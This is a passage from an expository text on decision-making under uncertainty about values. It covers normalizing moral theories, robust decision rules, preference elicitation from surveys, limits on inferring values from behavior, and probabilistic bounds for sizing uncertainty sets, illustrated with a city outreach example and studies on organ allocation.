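Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves toward a target. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the harder versions, the robot had 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava detector, and the designer's proxy gave 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Robots that planned for the worst case entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the proxy literally. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or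 target, partly because it could misclassify lava as the target.

The paper's appendix explains why worst-case planning needs a further choice. Adding a constant to every feature changes the scores by a different amount under each weight list. This shift doesn't affect the inference step or a robot that maximizes its average score over the sample, but it can change what a worst-case planner does. Suppose the shift gives one of two actions a score of zero under every weight list. The worst-case planner will then take that action unless the other scores above zero under every list in the sample, because it compares actions by their lowest scores. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the zeros of a feature encoding are typically arbitrary, so the robot's choice would depend on how the features happened to be encoded.

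They compared three baselines for fixing the zero:

- The robot's starting state scores zero under every weight list, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- The average features from training score zero, so an uncertain robot tries to match its behavior there.
- Each weight list's scores are reduced by the logarithm of the sum of exp(w·φ) over all routes, which roughly corrects for how much reward was available in total.

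Matching the training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot usually had a route available like the ones it knew. They expect the right baseline to vary with the situation. The comparison was preliminary, meant to select a planning method for the main experiment. Performance depended more on how the robot chose the worst weight list than on the baseline, and was much better when it chose a list separately at each step instead of one for the whole route. The sample was probably too small to include a list that was pessimistic about every kind of terrain, and the more cautious step-by-step rule made up for this.

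The paper acknowledges other limits of the method. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The candidate reward functions are all linear in the features, and the method is unlikely to work unless one of them is close to the true reward function. The model also treats the designer's errors as independent, although real designers may make systematic ones.

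### Measuring from the status quo

The starting-state baseline is a special case of a general method, which picks an option q and replaces each v_i(x) with v_i(x) − v_i(q). Every value function then gives q a score of zero, so another option can have a worst score above zero only if every value function in the set prefers it to q. In the city with v1 and v2, if q is E, T or M, maximin chooses q. If q is N, the scores are unchanged, and maximin chooses M, which both value functions prefer to N.

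If the city has no outreach at present, N is the obvious candidate for q. The system then acts only if every value function rates the action above N, and this test does not depend on units. The choice among the options that pass still does, since halving v2 switches it from M to T as before. The value function by which it is hardest to improve on N tends to give the lowest score, and so has the most influence.

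Adding v3 (freedom from interference) changes the outcome more. It scores all three kinds of outreach below N, so none of them passes and the system does nothing, whereas maximin on the original scores chose T. With a status quo baseline, each value function added to the set could block a change on its own. This may be sensible for a robot near unfamiliar terrain, but it is harder to defend when the present arrangements are part of the disagreement. The city would also have to decide whether the status quo means no outreach or, say, last year's program.

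### Giving each value function the same spread

A designer can instead take the scale from the value functions themselves. Range normalization gives each function's worst option 0 and its best option 1:

r_i(x) = (v_i(x) − min v_i) / (max v_i − min v_i).

The city's scores already have this form, apart from a factor of ten.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization for people who are uncertain which moral theory is right. Philosophers working on this problem usually recommend giving each theory a credence (a degree of belief), weighting its scores by that credence, and choosing the option with the highest total. That also requires a common scale. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue against range normalization with the case of Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at the door to save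 her family. She has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scores run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Her other 1 percent is in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into little more than permitted and forbidden. Range normalization makes the lie as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one. Under this rule, Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 percent.

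Robust rules are worse in this respect because they ignore credences. Under range-normalized minimax regret, the lie has a regret of 1 whenever the absolutist theory is in the set, while refusing to lie has a regret of almost 0, since one family is a tiny part of a range of twenty billion lives.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer variance normalization, which divides each function's scores by their standard deviation σ_i:

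z_i(x) = (v_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i,

where μ_i is the mean score. They want theories with equal credence to have an equal say in decisions, and they offer two arguments that equal variance achieves this. In the geometric one, a value function over n options is a point in n-dimensional space. The functions that score every option the same form a line, and a function on that line has no influence on the choice. Distance from the line can therefore measure how much say a function has. The nearest point on the line gives every option the mean score, so the distance is the square root of the sum of (v(x) − μ)², which is proportional to the standard deviation. The argument assumes the ordinary way of measuring distance. If distance means the largest gap on any single option, it leads to range normalization instead.

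The other argument comes from the study of voting power. It requires that a tiny increase in a theory's credence improve the expected result, as judged by that theory, by the same amount for every theory. Given certain assumptions about how little the decision maker knows beforehand, only variance normalization meets this requirement.

Both arguments concern a decision maker who weights theories by credence. Maximin instead judges each option only by the value function that scores it lowest, so equal variance does not ensure an equal say. The choice of zero point also needs a separate justification. Subtracting each function's mean does not change how a weighted total ranks the options, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe it as a convenience, but it can change which option maximin chooses.

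Variance also depends on how the options are listed. With v1 and v2, variance-normalized maximin chooses M from the city's four plans. Suppose a planner replaces E with twelve versions that differ only in the color of the leaflets. The mean of v1 rises to 8.9, which puts M below average, and the mean of v2 falls to 2.7, which leaves E only slightly below average. The worst scores become −0.31 for E and −0.36 for M, so the system chooses E. Counting the twelve versions as one plan would prevent this, but then someone has to judge which plans are the same.

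The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five methods and finds that only range normalization is unaffected by duplicates. It calls range normalization the "dumbest" of the methods but concludes that it has the best formal properties. Its author worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, and the collaborators came to favor different methods, which suggests that mathematics alone will not settle the choice.

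### An option that nobody chooses

Range normalization also has a problem with menus. The table shows each plan's largest range-normalized regret across all three value functions, first on the full menu and then after the city deletes N.

| Plan | Full menu | Without N |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 |
| T | 0.8 | 1 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| N | 1 | – |

The system chooses T from the full menu but chooses M when N is deleted, even though it never chose N. On the full menu, v3 scores N far above T and M, which gives T a regret of 0.8 and M a regret of 0.9. Without N, v1's scores run only from 6 to 10, and T has a regret of 1 because it is at the bottom of that range. M is in the middle of the range for v1 and v3 and somewhat above the middle for v2.

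Both the scale and the regret criterion contribute to the problem. If the designers keep the original scores when they delete N, the largest regrets are 8 for E, 4 for T and 3 for M, so minimax regret still switches to M. Maximin chooses T from both menus when it uses the original scores, but switches to M when the scores are range-normalized.

One could defend the switch on the grounds that a lot can be lost under v3 when N is on the menu and very little when it is not, so a rule that responds to what is at stake should respond to deleting N. But such a rule also lets whoever writes the menu steer the decision by adding or removing options that nobody will pick.

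Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that rescaling for each menu separately can also produce cyclic choices. Suppose one theory has a credence of 0.4 and ranks C over B over A. Two others have a credence of 0.3 each. One ranks A over C over B, and the other ranks B over A over C. On a two-option menu, rescaling gives each theory's preferred option the same lead over the other option, so the option with more credence behind it wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this cycle only because they produce a tie whenever two members of the set with equal leads disagree about a pair.

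A series of such choices can also lead to an outcome that is worse according to every theory. Suppose designers give three theories equal credence and must accept or reject three proposals. Accepting a proposal gains 1 point on two of the theories and loses 10 on the third, which is a different theory each time. If the designers rescale each decision separately, the two gains outweigh the one loss every time, so they accept all three proposals and end up 8 points down on every theory. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* argues that variance normalization and several other methods that avoid comparing theories directly are open to this kind of failure.

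Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to fix the scale once, using the expected variance across all the menus the decision maker might face. This also allows a decision to matter more to one theory than to another. They concede that this would be hard to apply, but say they are describing what makes a choice correct, not giving a procedure. The designer of an AI system needs a procedure, and would have to estimate in advance which menus the system will face.

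### Certainty equivalents

When outcomes are amounts of money, money can serve as the common scale. The certainty equivalent of a gamble p under a utility function v is the sure amount that has the same utility as the gamble, or c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p[v]). Multiplying v by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the certainty equivalent, because the inverse function reverses both steps. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) studies people who have a set of utility functions and value each gamble at its lowest certainty equivalent across the set. For example, someone who is unsure whether a 50% chance of winning $10,000 is worth $3,500 or $4,500 would pay at most $3,500 for it.

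This worst case also follows from a rule for completing incomplete preferences. Suppose a set of utility functions represents someone's incomplete preferences under the unanimity rule, and the person takes the sure amount whenever they cannot rank it against a gamble. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that this person must value each gamble by its lowest certainty equivalent across the same set of functions. No separate choice of units is needed. The size of the set also has a clear meaning, because adding functions can only lower a gamble's value or leave it the same, and so makes the person more cautious about risk.

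The method becomes less secure when outcomes include goods other than money. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) extends it to bundles and gives the example of someone who is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2, and so will pay at most $1 for a mug but will not sell one for less than $2. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that measuring in money is "not entirely without loss". The cautious choice can depend on which good is used as the measure, as when this person chooses between $3 and two mugs. Measured in money, the mugs may be worth only $2, so the cautious choice is the $3. Measured in mugs, the $3 may be worth only one and a half, so the cautious choice is the two mugs. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) avoids picking one good as the measure by defining the certainty equivalent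 as a set of bundles, but then there is no single lowest number to maximize.

For the city, the natural measure of a plan would be the increase in the clinic budget that a value function scores the same as the plan. This could work for v1 and v2, since clinics produce health, but it could fail for v3. If clinic spending does almost nothing for freedom from interference, a small loss of freedom converts into an enormous sum. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests giving a dollar the same value under every theory but, seeing this difficulty, proposes using a broad basket of resources instead of dollars. That helps only if every value function gives the basket some weight.

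### Theories that may not be comparable

According to Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, several philosophers hold that moral theories can never be compared on a common scale, and John Broome thinks they almost never can. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, favors it, and average utilitarianism opposes it. Nothing obvious determines whether rejecting the policy would be a worse mistake under total utilitarianism than accepting it would be under average utilitarianism. The answer depends on the assumption used to link the two scales. If both theories put the same value on changes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism decides almost every choice in a world of billions, whereas average utilitarianism does if the values match in a world of 10^100 people.

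In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) start from incomparability and train AI agents in grid-world versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it toward one person. Under utilitarianism, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, here a rule against actively causing harm, the scores are −1 and 0, and under a "boosted" version of deontology they are −10 and 0. Ecoffet and Lehman see no fact of the matter about which version is right. Switching between them greatly changes the behavior of an agent that maximizes the credence-weighted total, but doesn't affect one that uses variance normalization.

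Variance normalization still depends on which actions are available. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, the agent never took it but in many cases stopped diverting the trolley. In a calculation for a single decision with five people on the track, the agent diverts the trolley without doomsday available if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 percent. Adding doomsday raises the required credence to about 89 percent, because it widens the spread of utilitarian scores so much that the gap between one death and five nearly vanishes after rescaling.

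Ecoffet and Lehman also tried a method that does not compare scores between theories. Instead, each theory has a budget of votes to spend across decisions. Doomsday did not affect this method. But in a single decision, the theory with the most credence won however little it had at stake, and the agent almost never chose an available compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that no method will avoid every such flaw. They also note that people seem able to make these trade-offs, so a common scale may be difficult but not impossible to find, and researchers might infer one from people's choices.

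Both v1 and v2 count health, so the city could put them on a common scale by giving a year of healthy life for one of its worst-off residents the same value under both. Matching value functions on something they share can still have extreme results. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider a theory that agrees with utilitarianism about the value of saving lives but forbids any lie that saves fewer than 10^100 of them. If saving a life has the same value under both theories, even a 0.0001 percent credence in the theory that forbids such lies rules out lying to save billions of people.

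Which scale makes sense also depends on what the set represents. If the value functions belong to different residents, giving each the same range or variance can be a fair compromise, even if the residents' scores aren't truly comparable. If the designers are instead looking for one true value function, fairness to the candidates seems irrelevant, since a theory on which little is at stake should presumably have little influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether giving theories an equal say has any bearing on how they really compare.

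### Size depends on scale

On the original scores, adding v3 to the city's set cut the guaranteed score from 7 to 2 and doubled the price of robustness. If the designers first add 8 to all of v3's scores, the lowest score of every plan is the same as it was without v3, and maximin still chooses M with a guarantee of 7. Dividing v3 by ten has the same effect on minimax regret. The set contains the same preferences each time, but v3 either transforms the decision or has no effect on it. It follows that nobody can say how large a set effectively is under these two rules before choosing a scale. A statement that the set costs 4 points, or reaches a distance of 2 from the nominal value function, has no definite meaning until then. (Proportional regret, which a later section considers as a sizing tool, removes the units but still needs a zero point.)

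Of the three rules, only unanimity gives the same ranking whatever units and zeros are used and keeps its ranking of the other plans when N is deleted. But it leaves E, T and M unranked even with just v1 and v2. Levi's rule permits any option that is best under some member or blend. It doesn't depend on units or zeros either, but it can also leave several options open. A designer who needs a single choice must therefore add a scale or some other way to decide.

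The scale does not always have to be exact. If N is the zero for both v1 and v2, and v2 is multiplied by a number k, maximin chooses M for any k between about 0.86 and 4, and minimax regret chooses M for any k between 0.25 and about 1.33. A designer who can defend only a rough comparison, for example that a point of v2 is worth between 0.9 and 1.3 points of v1, can therefore still defend M under either rule.

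## Building the set from people's answers

Designers who need a rough comparison of this kind can ask people for it. If a resident would give up some total health so that the worst off gain more, designers learn something about what a point of v2 is worth to that resident in points of v1. Preference robust optimization turns such answers into a set of candidate functions, and it is the closest thing in operations research to a method for building an admissible set.

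Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, study decisions with uncertain outcomes, such as how to invest. Like Wu and colleagues, they keep the utility functions that fit the person's answers and have a certain general shape.

Suppose someone prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so the answer removes from the set every function that gives $40 a utility below 0.5.

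Assumptions about the shape of u cut the set further. If the person is risk averse, the graph of u never dips below a straight line between two of its points, so the same answer implies that u(20) is at least 0.25 and u(70) at least 0.75. An analyst who assumes only that more money is never worse learns that u(70) is at least 0.5 but learns nothing about u(20). Armbruster and Delage also allow other shapes, such as an S-shaped function for someone who avoids risk with gains but seeks it with losses. The same answers can therefore leave a small set or a large one, depending on what the analyst assumes about people in general.

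### Two weights and two answers

The method carries over to the city if v1 and v2 become two criteria that one person weighs against each other. Let w be the weight that a council member puts on total health, and 1 − w the weight on gain to the worst off. Each w between 0 and 1 is then a candidate value function, which scores E at 2 + 8w, T at 10 − 4w, M at 7 + w and N at 0. (Making the weights add up to 1 is a choice of scale.)

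The analyst describes some hypothetical plans by their scores on the two criteria and asks the council member to compare them.

- Plan A scores 9 for total health and 3 for the worst off, while plan B scores 5 and 7. The council member prefers B, so 9w + 3(1 − w) ≤ 5w + 7(1 − w), which means that w is at most 0.5.
- Plan C scores 9 and 4, while plan D scores 1 and 6. The council member prefers C, so w is at least 0.2.

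| Plan | Lowest score, w from 0 to 1 | Lowest score, w from 0.2 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| E (broad) | 2 | 3.6 |
| T (targeted) | 6 | 8 |
| M (mixed) | 7 | 7.2 |
| N (none) | 0 | 0 |

The two answers move the maximin choice from M to T and raise the guaranteed score from 7 to 8. T is also the best of the four plans for every weight that remains, so its largest regret is zero. The analyst still knows w only roughly, but knowing it more precisely would not change this decision.

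Which questions to ask is a decision problem of its own. Many methods pick the question that will shrink the set the most. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, instead pick the question that will most improve the eventual recommendation, even if the answer turns out to be the least helpful one possible:

max over questions of [ min over answers of ( max over x of [ min over u in the remaining set of f(x, u) ] ) ].

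The inner two steps solve the protected problem again for the set that each answer would leave. In the city example, asking whether the weight is above or below 0.5 would halve the set and guarantee a score of at least 7.5. Asking whether it is above or below 0.6 would guarantee 7.6, because T and M score the same at that weight and the answer shows which of them is safer.

Vayanos and colleagues had in mind people such as the officials who allocate housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. These officials can choose between two policies but would find it very hard to spell out all their preferences. Such surveys usually stop at about ten questions to avoid tiring people, so the choice of questions matters a lot.

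### Contradictory answers

People sometimes contradict themselves, and an analyst who took every answer literally could end up with an empty set. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013), as Vayanos and colleagues describe their method, put a limit on how many answers may be wrong. Vayanos and colleagues limit the total size of the errors. Each answer k gets an allowance ε_k of zero or more, and a preference for a over b requires only that

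f(a, u) ≥ f(b, u) − ε_k, where the allowances add up to at most Γ.

This Γ is a tolerance for inconsistent answers, whereas Bertsimas and Sim's Γ limits how many coefficients can deviate. In both cases, a larger Γ means a larger set.

Limiting the number of errors and limiting their total size can lead to different decisions. If one of the council member's two answers may be wrong, every weight from 0 to 1 is possible again, since each fits at least one answer, and maximin goes back to M. If the errors may total up to 1 point, w lies between 0.1 and 0.625 and maximin still chooses T. It switches to M only when Γ exceeds 2, and the answers no longer exclude any weights when Γ reaches 4. A limit on total size suits people who waver between plans they find nearly equal, while a limit on the number of errors is better for people who occasionally press the wrong button, because such an error can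 be large.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tried the total-error method on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants imagined working in May 2020 at a hospital with more COVID-19 patients than critical care beds, and compared policies for allocating the beds. The researchers had simulated 25 policies using data from the United Kingdom and recorded 16 features of each, including the life-years saved and the chance of survival in six age groups.

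Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones. The researchers randomized which set came first and put three unrelated puzzles between them. For each set of answers, they then found the policy with the best worst case, and they asked the participant to choose between the two policies.

The experiment recruited 250 people, of whom 193 remained after repeat attempts and careless responses were removed. At the end, about a fifth were indifferent between the policy based on the robust questions and the one based on random questions, in some cases because the two policies were the same. Of the other 155, 94 preferred the policy based on the robust questions and 61 preferred the other. This difference of 33 people, or 21 percent of the 155, is the paper's main result. The average guaranteed utility was also higher with the robust questions (0.60 versus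 0.52).

The experiment supports the method's way of choosing questions, although random questions were the only alternative tested. It provides little evidence about the right size for the set, because both recommendations used the same worst-case rule and the same Γ. Johnston and colleagues also do not claim that either policy was the participant's favorite among the 25.

They set Γ with a formula that assumes independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. After k answers,

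Γ(k) = 2σ√k · erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

where p is the probability that the errors stay within the limit and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, Γ is 0.18 after one answer and 0.57 after ten. It grows more slowly than the number of answers because independent errors partly cancel out. If a participant misunderstood the same feature in every question, the errors would not cancel and this Γ could be too small. Johnston and colleagues also had to guess σ, since they could not check it without knowing the participants' true utilities. They deliberately guessed high and accepted that the results might be too cautious.

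A tolerance for errors can also hide a mistake in the analyst's model. Suppose the council member actually wants every plan to score at least 5 for the worst off and, among plans that do, wants the most total health. They prefer B to A, which implies that w is at most 0.5. The analyst then asks them to compare a plan that scores 9 and 5 with one that scores 5 and 10. They prefer the first, which implies that w is at least 0.56. Both answers follow the council member's rule, but they contradict each other if the analyst assumes fixed weights. Setting Γ at 0.45 removes the contradiction and leaves a narrow range of weights around 0.55, all of which rank T first. The council member would choose M, which has more total health than T and also clears the minimum. The small set makes the recommendation of T look secure, but the candidates never included the council member's true value function.

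### Errors, indecision and changed minds

Researchers can measure how often people contradict themselves by asking the same question again. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites a 2001 study by J. D. Hey as finding that people make the same choice between gambles about 75 to 85 percent of the time when asked again.

The figures for moral choices are similar. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent for controversial pairs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins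 and colleagues, 2025) found in a similar study of 404 people, over three to five sessions, that participants changed their answers about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

The figures for gambles and kidneys are closer than they look, because someone who gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer on two occasions only about 76 percent of the time.

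Chen and Liu show how such inconsistency could determine the size of a set. In their model, a person who compares two gambles adds a random error to the expected utility of each and picks the higher total. The probability of choosing a over b is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(V_a − V_b)/σ)),

where V is expected utility and σ measures the size of the errors. When V_a and V_b are equal, the person chooses each half the time, and as the gap grows the choice becomes nearly certain. Chen and Liu estimate the utility function and σ together from the person's choices, and they prove a limit on the estimation error that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(N/K), where K is the number of comparisons and N is the number of different payoffs in them. They suggest that later work could build a set around the estimated function and use this limit to choose its radius. Four times as many comparisons would then halve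 the radius. The comparisons have to be varied, however, because asking the same few questions over and over may leave an error that never goes away.

A researcher can count how often someone changes their answer about which of two patients should get a kidney. If the person's answers come from a value function and the model of errors is correct, the researcher can use this count to estimate how likely a set is to contain that function. But the count doesn't measure how often the person is right, because someone who gives the same answer in ten sessions could be wrong every time. A set with 90 percent coverage of a person's preferences therefore need not have a 90 percent chance of containing the right values.

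Not every changed answer is an error. Boerstler and colleagues found very few changes on easy questions, whereas people should make slips about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. Participants in the same study were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 percent of trials. People who click through quickly might miss their own mistakes, but carelessness probably explains only a small share of the changes.

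Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores in a model fitted to the person's other choices. This could mean that people have precise preferences but make errors when two options are nearly tied. It could also mean that they have no settled preference between the two and pick one because they have to answer. The small-improvement test from the sorbet and pie example could help separate these explanations. If a pair is nearly tied, giving one patient a few more years of expected life should make most answers favor that patient. If the person is undecided, the answers may stay split.

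Chen and Liu's model allows only for near ties. When someone's answers split evenly, the options are treated as having equal utility, and more data would make the estimate of a tie more precise. Analysts can make a similar mistake with surveys that let people decline to choose. Johnston and colleagues let participants say they were indifferent, and treated this as evidence that the two policies were about equally good. An analyst needs to offer "I don't know" as a separate answer, as Nielsen and Rigotti did.

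Some people seem to change their minds. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time between sessions. Keswani and several of the same colleagues interviewed people about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Some participants changed their view of which features mattered while explaining it. One kept coming back to how much a patient would be able to work, "even though I said that shouldn't matter."

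Often we cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is correct. Many participants in the larger study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that the participants may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers better evidence, or working out what they thought, which would make their later answers better evidence. The researchers conclude that surveys should also collect people's reasons.

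The size of the set should depend on why the person's answers are inconsistent. More answers should shrink the allowance for random errors but not the gaps left by real indecision. If the person has changed their mind, the older answers should no longer constrain the set, and averaging them with the new ones could produce a view the person never held.

### What behavior cannot reveal

All these methods assume that people tend to choose what they value more. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can learn without that assumption. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the person's rewards into behavior and includes all their biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behavior, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

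Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for any behavior π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. A less extreme example is the council member who chose B over A. They may care most about the worst off and choose sensibly, or they may care most about total health and reliably choose the plan they value less. Both descriptions fit the answer. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

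So if the observer assumes nothing about planners, behavior excludes no reward function at all, and the admissible set is as large as it can be. A robust decision rule is of limited use with a set like that. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which can be written as

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · [ max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R) ],

where Reg(π, R) is the regret of policy π under R. Whatever the system does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

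To see where the half comes from, take the policy and reward function that give the largest regret, and call that regret G. Under that reward function, the system's own policy either falls short of the best policy by at least G/2 or beats the worst one by at least G/2. If it beats the worst one, reversing the sign of every reward makes that policy better than the system's by at least G/2. The city would face this problem if its set contained both v1 and its exact opposite. The largest regrets would then be 10 for E, 6 for T, 8 for M and 10 for N, so even T, the safest plan, could miss out on more than half of the 10 points at stake.

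Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. They argue that some of the simplest pairs are useless, such as one in which a person values nothing and happens to behave as they do. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible account also gives an opposite account of about the same complexity. This part of the argument is less formal than the first theorem, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

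Armstrong and Mindermann argue that learning people's values requires "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward function, which observation cannot supply. They do not conclude that the task is hopeless. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions. They also mention work on learning how people plan by assuming that their planning is close to rational apart from random errors, and by training on examples.

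Even a modest assumption can restore a lot. If people are more likely to choose the better of two options than the worse one, whatever the options are, then the choice they make most often over many repetitions shows which they prefer. This rules out the council member who reliably picks the plan they value less. The assumption fails when an error is systematic, for example if most people give too much weight to whichever feature appears at the top of the screen. Boerstler and colleagues varied the order of the features between sessions, which reduces that particular risk. In general, though, an assumption about how people answer helps to determine the size of the set, just as risk aversion did, and the answers alone cannot confirm it. (The assumption also fails if people answer dishonestly, which is a separate problem.)

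### Values for allocating donor hearts

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) derived a policy from people's answers. Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked which of two patients should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked which outcomes people wanted from the whole system, then used an algorithm to find a policy that would achieve them. Respondents compared outcomes on six measures, including life-years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups and the distance that hearts travel.

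The method assumes that each respondent's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures. Zilberstein and colleagues justify some assumption of this kind by proving that, if an analyst knows only that more of a good thing is never worse, finding the outcome that maximizes two people's combined utility can require a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of measures.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering about 40 questions each on average (range 17 to 74). They then answered ten more, which the researchers used to test the weights. The weights predicted 75.8 percent of these answers, or 80 percent excluding those where the respondent said "too close to call". People agreed with themselves about as often in the repeated choices above, so much of the remaining error could be noise in the answers. Large language models that also read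 respondents' written explanations did no better. For the 13 people who gave explanations, the weights predicted 82.3 percent of the answers and the best language model method predicted 79.2 percent, a difference of only about four answers out of 130.

Successful predictions support the use of weighted sums, but they cannot resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because a respondent with the opposite values and a reversed planner would have given the same answers.

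Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to maximize the resulting utility function. They tested it in a simulation based on transplant records from April to December 2019. The new policy achieved 95 percent of the utility possible with perfect knowledge of future patients and donors, while the current US policy achieved 66 percent. This comparison favors the new policy, which was trained to maximize the same utility function used to score both. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most life-years to gain achieved 92 percent, so most of the improvement over the current policy did not depend on the finer details of people's weights.

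The averaging also removed disagreement that might be worth keeping for robust planning. The weight on life-years gained per donor averaged 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The weight on transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match averaged only 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that a few respondents cared about it far more than the rest. A designer could put all 26 value functions in the admissible set instead of their average, and the system would then have to protect the people who hold unusual views.

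Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that would remain useful when changes in medical practice or the supply of donors altered the available policies. They warn that a limit on regret for one set of policies does not generally carry over to another, whereas a close estimate of the weights does. For example, the council member's answers put w between 0.2 and 0.5, which left T with no regret on the original menu. Suppose that next year the city has to choose between a plan that scores 9 for total health and 3 for the worst off and a plan that scores 3 and 7. The first is better if w is above 0.4, and the second if w is below 0.4. The same set of weights now leaves a possible regret of up to 2 points for the first plan and 1 point for the second, so an analyst who stopped asking questions when the regret reached zero would have to start asking again.

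Estimating the weights closely takes more questions and depends more on accurate answers. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the answers contain no errors, their method's estimate comes within a chosen distance of the true weights. They set this distance at 0.05. When they simulated respondents who made large errors, the distance stayed below 0.35, which is seven times the target.

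## Sizing the set by the probability of failure

Zilberstein and colleagues had to choose the distance of 0.05 themselves. Operations researchers often choose a tolerable probability of failure instead, such as 1 percent, and calculate how large the set must be to keep the risk below that level. Bertsimas and colleagues call guarantees of this kind a central question in the field.

Here, a decision fails when it falls short of what the protected problem guaranteed. A bridge might bend further than its design allows, or a health plan might score lower under the right value function than was guaranteed.

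### From a tolerable risk to a size

Suppose a plan's score is a weighted sum of its results on n criteria, and the designers are unsure of the weights. Let criterion j have a weight of w_j − d_j·z_j, where w_j is the nominal weight, d_j is the largest error the designers think possible, and z_j is an unknown number between −1 and 1. If the plan scores x_j on criterion j, the errors reduce its total score by

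L = c_1·z_1 + … + c_n·z_n, where c_j = d_j·x_j.

An ellipsoidal set of radius Ω (omega) contains every combination of errors for which z_1² + … + z_n² is at most Ω². The largest loss within this set is Ω·C, where C is the square root of c_1² + … + c_n². The guaranteed score already accounts for a loss of that size, so the plan fails only if L is larger than Ω·C. Deriving an upper limit on the probability of failure takes four steps.

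1. A positive quantity cannot often be far above its own average. So for any t > 0, the probability that L exceeds Ω·C is at most the average of exp(t·L) divided by exp(t·Ω·C). This step assumes only that the errors have a probability distribution.
2. If the errors are independent, the average of exp(t·L) is the product of the averages of exp(t·c_j·z_j) for the separate weights.
3. If z_j stays between −1 and 1 and averages zero, which means that the nominal weight is not biased, then the average of exp(t·c_j·z_j) is at most exp(t²·c_j²/2).
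4. The limit is therefore exp(t²·C²/2 − t·Ω·C). It is lowest at t = Ω/C, which gives

probability of failure ≤ exp(−Ω²/2).

Under Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's bound, a planner who can tolerate a 1 percent risk of failure needs a radius of about 3.03, regardless of the number of weights. One who can tolerate only a 0.1 percent risk needs a radius of about 3.72.

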